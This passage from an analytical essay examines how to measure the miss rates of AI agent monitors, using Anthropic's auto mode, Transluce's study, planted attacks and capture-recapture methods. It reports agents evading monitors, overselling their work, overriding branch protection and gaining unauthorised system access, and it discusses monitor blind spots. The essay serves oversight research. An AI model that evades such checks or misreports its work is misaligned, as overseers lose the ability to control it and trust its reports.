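Claude Code's auto mode has the first two of the three stages. The published error rates for the filter alone and for the full pipeline imply that the slower model flagged about 89% of the real dangerous actions that reached it and 5% of the ordinary ones. The filter had already removed the actions it classified as harmless, so these are not the slower model's rates on all actions. The next table applies the published rates to the 100,000 invented transcripts and adds the example reviewers.

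| How far the transcript got | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Reviewers' correct marks | Reviewers' false marks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter passed it | 33 | 91,042 | 30 | 455 |
| Filter flagged it, slower model cleared it | 52 | 8,060 | 47 | 40 |
| Both flagged it | 415 | 398 | 374 | 2 |

If reviewers read only what both stages flagged, they would confirm 374 real incidents and learn nothing about the other 85 cases. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* uses the term "extreme verification bias" for a similar design, in which nobody checks the patients who test negative on both tests.

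An audit should sample the transcripts that the slower model cleared separately from those that the filter passed. Among the transcripts that the slower model cleared, about one in 156 contains misbehaviour, and more than half of the reviewers' marks are correct. Among those that the filter passed, about one in 2,760 contains misbehaviour, and 6% of the marks are correct. Auditors could therefore learn a good deal about the slower model's misses from a modest sample of the transcripts it cleared. Measuring the filter's misses would require far more reading, and specialists would have to recheck nearly every mark.

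Audits can also miss cases that never reach a reviewer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The agentic search used to find those transcripts had missed another set with internet access, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. A scan of that set found a fourth incident, which no judge, however accurate, could have found in the original 141,000 transcripts.

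### Anthropic's regrading of flagged sessions

Anthropic used a two-stage design to compare auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. Its safety pipeline first flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, and the study used only those from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The model found harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level tested.

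These are shares of flagged sessions. To estimate the share of all sessions with serious harm, we would need

share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm / pipeline's sensitivity to serious harm.

Suppose the pipeline had equal sensitivity in both modes but flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, it would have flagged 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 auto mode ones, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Flag rates could easily differ, because auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the pipeline more activity to flag, and because it may also flag attempts that auto mode had already blocked. If the pipeline instead flagged manual sessions more often, the true advantage of auto mode would be larger than the published figure.

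The grader's errors also affect the comparison between modes. If it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of the flagged sessions that had none, and caught 90% of real cases, the true shares would be 4.9% for manual sessions and 0.5% for the other mode, a much larger ratio than in the published figures. But this calculation assumes the same error rates in both modes. The grader might treat a user's approval of a command as a request in some sessions and not in others, and this could affect mainly the manual ones. A false alarm rate about four percentage points higher in manual sessions would be enough to produce the whole gap.

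Even if the counts were perfect, auto mode might not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users were already doing this in May and June, manual sessions would have included more of the work that could cause production-level harm.

To support a claim about all sessions, Anthropic would need the number of sessions and flags in each mode, and grades for a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode. People who could not tell which mode a session had used would also have to check some of the grades. A claim about the effect of auto mode would also require randomly assigned modes, or at least a comparison of similar tasks. The company's experiment with paid testers compared people and auto mode on the same commands, which avoids the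 problem of users choosing their own mode, but those commands were not a sample of ordinary work.

### Rechecking severe flags in the wild

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, avoided one of these problems by having a model, Claude Opus 5, judge every session. The study covered about 8,600 sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of real coding sessions collected from open-source developers' public repositories. The model looked for "overselling", which meant giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported, and "monitor evasion", which meant weakening or skipping a check without permission.

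| | SWE-chat: any | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce: any | Transluce: severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers particularly wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases. They refined the instructions by checking severe flags by hand, then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recheck every severe flag. It had to write the best case that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the judgement. This is a sequence in which both models must agree, so

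share confirmed as severe = p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂,

where p is the true share of severe sessions, s₁ and f₁ are the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and s₂ and f₂ are the rates at which the second model upholds correct and incorrect flags.

Rechecking can only lower the measured rate, because the second model rechecks only the sessions that the judge considered severe. The published percentages are compatible with different true rates, depending on how often the judge and the second model err. If the judge caught 80% of severe cases, and the second model upheld 90% of those and rejected every false flag, a confirmed rate of 1.9% would imply a true rate of 2.6%. If the judge also wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, and the second model upheld half of these mistakes, the true rate would be 2.0%.

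The judge probably missed some cases. The researchers found lies by omission hard to detect, since finding them required checking the whole transcript for something the agent had not done. They also told the judge to treat a case as not severe whenever the transcript left doubt. Both factors make the severe rate look more like a minimum, but some of the confirmed cases may not have been misbehaviour. In one, an agent repeatedly merged code and overrode branch protection, and the user responded by asking for more changes, which may have been tacit consent.

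The severe rate would be much more informative if people carefully read a few hundred random sessions. In SWE-chat, the judge and the second model flagged severe monitor evasion in about 95 of 4,990 sessions. If people thoroughly checked a random 300 of the other 4,895 and found no severe cases, they could be 95% confident that the two models had missed at most about 49. If all 95 flagged cases were genuine, the models would then have caught at least 66% of the severe cases.

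Extending the result to coding agents in general would require a random sample of users that included private projects, and an interval that allowed for similarities between sessions from the same person. Monitor evasion was about twenty times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, so the rate depends heavily on which users are sampled. A single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules for code review that the agents could break. Many other sessions had no checks to evade. It would also help to report how often agents evaded a check when there was one, because the overall rate falls when more people use agents without any checks.

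## Planted cases and employee reports

Random audits take a lot of work because reviewers must look for a few misses among thousands of harmless transcripts. Developers can avoid this search by testing the monitor on misbehaviour they planted or on real incidents that employees noticed. Both methods provide cases known to be misbehaviour, but the monitor may catch a different share of the misbehaviour that nobody planted or noticed.

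### What planting can measure

Someone who inserts a dangerous command into a session knows that it is there, so no reviewer has to find it. If the planted cases are independent, the standard error of the monitor's estimated sensitivity is √[S(1 − S)/n], where S is the sensitivity and n is the number of cases. For a monitor that catches 80% of them, 62 cases are enough to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and 246 are enough for five points. The random audit of unflagged transcripts needed about 8,800 transcripts for ten-point precision and 28,000 for five-point precision.

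Planted cases cannot be used to estimate the prevalence of misbehaviour, because the evaluator decides how many to plant. The false alarm rate has to be measured on a separate set of harmless transcripts. Medical researchers call this a case-control or "two-gate" design. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues used one to study hearing tests for children starting school, because hearing loss was too rare for an ordinary study (*Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, 2016). They note that this design cannot be used to estimate predictive values directly, since these also depend on prevalence.

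A planted case also has to reach the monitor to test it. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode with 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The testers tried each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even without additional safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against the company's latest models, or less than one in 720. The agents resisted almost every attack, so the perfect result is good evidence about the whole system but almost none about the monitor's sensitivity.

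### Spectrum bias

Because sensitivity is an average over kinds of misbehaviour, planted cases give the wrong figure if their mix differs from the real one. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of blatant cases and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the planted cases are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 89.5%. If only half of real misbehaviour is blatant, its sensitivity in use is 67.5%. Planting more cases with the same mix would narrow the confidence interval around 89.5% without correcting the error. Epidemiologists call this error spectrum bias, because the patients in a study may have a different spectrum of disease from the patients a doctor will see.

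In an experiment similar to a planted-case study, researchers gave people known doses of drugs and tested whether trained police officers could recognise the effects. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested at more than one dose. The experiment's headline results came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level, so they probably overstated how well officers would do with less affected people.

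*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies, which found that case-control designs tended to overstate a test's performance threefold. Such reviews usually measure performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Overstating that ratio threefold would make a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour appear to catch 92%, if its specificity were measured correctly.

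Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smears from 1,781 women and found that accuracy varied with age, the study setting and the result of a virus test. They reserve the word "bias" for variation that also changes how much a result should alter a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease. Variation that isn't bias in this sense can still matter to people who want to know a monitor's miss rate. A monitor might flag 80% of misbehaviour and 1% of harmless transcripts in one company, and 40% and 0.5% in another. Its flags would be equally strong evidence of misbehaviour in both companies, but it would miss 20% of misbehaviour in the first and 60% in the second.

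Developers usually don't know the real mix of misbehaviour, so they can't measure sensitivity for each kind and reweight the results to match. They could still plant cases at several levels of subtlety, as in the drug experiment, and report each level separately, so that readers can see how quickly the monitor's performance declines as the cases get subtler.

### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

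Anthropic has published several miss rates for the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode.

| Dangerous actions | Number | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Apollo's inserted attacks, before improvements | not given | 12% | – |
| Apollo's inserted attacks, after improvements | not given | 7% | – |
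| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts and percentages. The gap between the first two rows, which come from the same version of the monitor, is unlikely to be due to chance and is better explained by the mix of cases. Whether a real action was dangerous often depended on what the user had authorised, but few users would authorise an agent to send secrets to an unknown server. The monitor changed between some of the later tests, so differences among the other rows could reflect the version as well as the cases.

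Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of these figures to ordinary use. But Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards, so they are not a random sample of real dangerous actions and exclude any that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed actions were also harder for the monitor to recognise, its true miss rate was above 17%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and to choose what information the monitor should see, which tends to make error rates look lower than they would be on new cases.

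Apollo's attacks provide a useful check against that problem. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic improved the monitor, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On these, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on the unseen attacks was 12%, the new one was about

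0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

The published 7% miss rate combines the unseen attacks with the shared ones, so it is probably slightly lower than the rate on unseen attacks alone. The improvement on unseen attacks is evidence that the changes generalised, at least to other attacks by the same testers. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Even so, the monitor missed a smaller share of these attacks than of the 52 real actions. An attack designed to be hard to catch can still be easier to recognise as wrong than a helpful agent going slightly too far.

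### Labels that depend on an unstated rule

Evaluators can also give an agent a task that it might easily overdo, and list in advance exactly what it may change. They can then use the list to identify dangerous actions without having to plant any. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 128 requests that left the limits of the user's authorisation vague, such as requests to cancel old computing jobs.

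Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of these never reached the monitor, but of the 91 unsafe actions the monitor did judge, it missed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it judged. Youden's J for the judged actions is −0.02, so on these tasks the monitor's verdicts carried almost no information about which actions were safe. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

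Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The monitors missed 13 of 24 unsafe actions by Claude Code, 78 of 84 by Codex and 28 of 35 by Qwen Code. The researchers found that the answer key called 132 of the 143 unsafe actions unsafe because they broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, the key allowed an agent to delete only files belonging to the user, but the request did not mention ownership.

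When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's monitor missed 2 of the 24 instead of 16, and its rate of wrongly blocking permitted actions fell from 42% to 2%. J rose from about −0.09 to 0.90. Most of the original misses were therefore due to missing information that a better monitor could not have supplied. An operator who wants to know how often colleagues' files will be lost should still count these as misses, since real users also leave rules unstated, but a developer comparing two monitors should probably use the requests with explicit rules.

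Results from a small planted set can also be unstable. Claude Code's monitor judged the same 24 unsafe actions under the original requests three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Averaging repeated runs would reduce this variation, but the sample would still contain only 24 different actions.

Planted misbehaviour needs harmless cases beside it, because a monitor that blocks too much can look nearly perfect when tested only on unsafe actions. When the researchers replaced the monitor's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor missed only 1 of the 24 unsafe actions. But the model refused all 197 second-stage requests to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a set of 224 permitted actions from other tasks.

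### How employee reports can measure sensitivity

An evaluator can test a monitor on real incidents, which avoids the question of whether planted ones are realistic. For example, an employee might discover that an agent deleted the wrong directory and report it without knowing whether the monitor flagged it. The evaluator can collect such reports and count how many of the incidents the monitor flagged.

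Let N be the total number of incidents, S the monitor's sensitivity and R the share of incidents that employees report. If the monitor's verdicts and the reports are conditionally independent, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Employees report it | Employees do not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor flags it | N × S × R | N × S × (1 − R) |
| Monitor misses it | N × (1 − S) × R | N × (1 − S) × (1 − R) |

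Among reported incidents, the share that the monitor flagged is

N × S × R / [N × S × R + N × (1 − S) × R] = S.

R cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if employees report only a tenth of all incidents. The same counts also give the total:

N = incidents the monitor caught × incidents employees reported / incidents in both lists.

This is the same capture-recapture estimate as for two monitors, with employee reports as the second list. Suppose reviewers confirm 400 incidents among the monitor's flags, employees report 50, and 40 are in both lists. The monitor's estimated sensitivity is then 40/50, or 80%, and the estimated total number of incidents, N, is 400 × 50 / 40 = 500. The evaluator must be able to tell when two records describe the same incident, because a failed match would look like a miss by the monitor.

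Public health agencies use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* divided the number of reported infections by a capture-recapture estimate of the total to obtain the reporting system's sensitivity. A common worry in such studies is that the lists of cases are not independent. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe or chronic cases. If severe cases are also more likely to appear in the other list, the two lists overlap too much, so the estimated total is too small and reporting looks more complete than it is.

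Two lists alone are not enough to show whether this has happened. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, researchers cannot directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case is equally likely to appear in them.

### OpenAI's perfect score

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The formulas therefore give a sensitivity of 100% and a total number of incidents equal to the number the monitor caught.

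Such a score means little without the number of reports. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which tested a gate that controls agents' commands, notes that its results of 23 dangerous actions blocked out of 23 and four out of four are compatible with true block rates as low as 85% and 40%, respectively.

GovAI raises the more serious objection that outsiders learn little from the result if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious, the monitor catches all of those and 30% of the subtle ones, and employees report only obvious ones. The monitor will then have flagged every reported incident, however many there are, although its true sensitivity is 65%.

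The comparison was still worth making, because the monitor could have failed it. Missing incidents plain enough for a busy employee to notice would have been an obvious fault. Passing the test rules out that fault but does not establish how many subtle incidents the monitor misses.

### A test with 1,053 known commands

All 1,053 substituted commands in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with paid testers were dangerous, so researchers can use the experiment to measure how inaccurate such a comparison can be.

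| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The next table shows what an evaluator would estimate if they did not know that there were 1,053 dangerous commands and treated the testers' refusals as employee reports. Anthropic did not publish these estimates, but they can be calculated from its counts.

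| | Estimate from refusals | True value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auto mode's sensitivity | 137 / 143 = 95.8% | 89.0% |
| Auto mode's miss rate | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| Dangerous commands | 937 × 143 / 137 = 978 | 1,053 |
| Commands that both let through | 800 × 6 / 137 = 35 | 110 |

The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the estimated miss rate is less than half the true rate, and the estimate's 95% interval, about 2% to 9%, excludes the true value.

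The odds ratio measures how strongly the two sets of verdicts are related. When a tester refused a command, the odds that auto mode also blocked it were 137 to 6, or about 23 to 1. When a tester approved it, they were 800 to 110, or about 7 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives

(137 × 110) / (800 × 6) = 3.1.

If the verdicts were independent, the odds ratio would be one. The 95% interval is about 1.4 to 7.3, which is fairly clear evidence of positive dependence.

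Tester fatigue probably did not cause the dependence between testers' refusals and auto mode's blocks. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. If one detector becomes less likely to catch cases over time but the other's chance of catching them stays the same, the cases that the first detector catches are still a fair sample for testing the second. Dependence arises when the same cases are easy or hard for both detectors, as some of these commands probably were.

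The bias also depends on what share of the cases the reference list contains. If the evaluator instead used auto mode's blocks to measure the testers, the estimated catch rate would be 14.6% (137/937), compared with a true rate of 13.6%. The odds ratio is the same, but auto mode's list contains 89% of all the commands, so the missing ones barely change the estimate. Employee reports, like the testers' refusals, are likely to miss most incidents.

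An evaluator who suspects that the two lists are dependent can take the estimated number of cases missing from both and multiply it by an assumed odds ratio. For the experiment, this gives the following results.

| Assumed odds ratio | Dangerous commands | Auto mode's sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 978 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 1,013 | 92.5% |
| 3.1 | 1,053 | 89.0% |
| 5 | 1,118 | 83.8% |
| 10 | 1,293 | 72.4% |

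Without the known total, the three observed counts would fit every row equally well. The odds ratio for real employee reports could well be higher than 3.1, because the experiment's commands were all clearly dangerous, whereas real misbehaviour ranges from obvious to almost invisible. The testers were also shown each command, while employees can report only the incidents they come across.

### Finding out how dependent the lists are

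Other assumptions can replace independence, but the answer then depends on them. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) analysed a bowel cancer screening study in which 5,727 people each had two stool tests. Doctors found cancer or large growths in 29 of the people with at least one positive result, but did not examine the 5,360 who tested negative on both. Liu and colleagues allowed for the tests making the same mistakes and tried several priors for their sensitivities. The two tests together caught an estimated 40% of cases under a pessimistic prior and 95% under an optimistic one.

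Data from another source are better than another prior. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing dependence between sources always requires an additional one. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* gives an example with three lists of breast cancer patients. Different pairs of lists gave estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766. Using the third list as a check, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.52 between the two that had given 958. Patients on one of those lists were less likely to be on the other, which made the estimate too high. Combining those two lists into one and comparing it with the third gave 803.

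For a monitor, the additional list could contain incidents found by a program that compares files before and after each session. Researchers can then fit log-linear models, as *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data* did for two inherited conditions in South Carolina. With three lists, such a model can allow every pair to be dependent, and estimates the cases in none of them as

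(in all three × only in A × only in B × only in C) / (only in A and B × only in A and C × only in B and C).

This estimate is correct if the odds ratio between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases not on it. It leaves out misbehaviour that could never enter any of the lists.

When dependence is probably positive, evaluators can report a limit instead of an estimate. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* did this for whooping cough. The researchers expected milder cases to escape both testing and reporting, so they chose an estimator designed to give a lower bound on the total. Evaluators of a monitor could similarly report that there were at least 978 dangerous commands and that the monitor's sensitivity was at most 95.8%, with an allowance for random error.

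A more direct solution is for developers to plant harmless imitations of misbehaviour where employees might notice them, then record which ones employees report and which ones the monitor flags. Because developers would know how many cases they planted, they could calculate the odds ratio between reporting and flagging and use it to correct the estimate from real reports. The correction would be sound only if the planted cases varied in obviousness about as much as real ones do.

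### What GovAI wants companies to report

OpenAI and Anthropic both test the monitors of their internal agents with artificial attacks, but GovAI concludes that the companies publish too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. For example, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag an attack transcript, but not how often the transcript gets through later filters and reaches a person.

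Those filters can greatly reduce the share of attacks that people see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes one developer whose monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human review. If the monitors flagged 90% of attacks but the filters kept only a third of those, people would see 30% of all attacks.

GovAI makes five recommendations, and each would help to answer a different question.

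| What companies should do | What outsiders could then estimate |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | How much activity is outside the monitors' reach |
| Report the share of artificial attacks sent to human review | The sensitivity of the monitors and filters together |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | The reviewers' own sensitivity to what they see |
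| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Whether detection comes early enough to limit the damage |
| Make artificial attacks similar to plausible real ones | Whether the two sensitivities apply to real attacks |

The first three figures can be multiplied:

share of attacks detected = share monitored × share sent to review × share escalated.

If these were 99%, 80% and 90%, people would detect and escalate 71% of attacks. If reviewers had confirmed 20 real incidents, that would imply about 28 in total. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues for a similar end-to-end measure, especially of how well human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

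The multiplication assumes that attacks are no more common where nobody is monitoring. An agent evading detection might do all its damage in the unmonitored 1%, and reporting coverage separately for each type of deployment would at least show where that could happen. If a company reports an average detection time of two hours, that figure leaves out every attack the company never detected. The share of all planted attacks detected within an hour, a day and a week would be more informative.

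The recommendation about realism is the hardest to check. A company could mix artificial attacks with confirmed real incidents and see whether experienced reviewers can tell them apart. If they can, the artificial attacks need more work. If they can't, the artificial attacks resemble detected incidents but may still differ from ones nobody detected.
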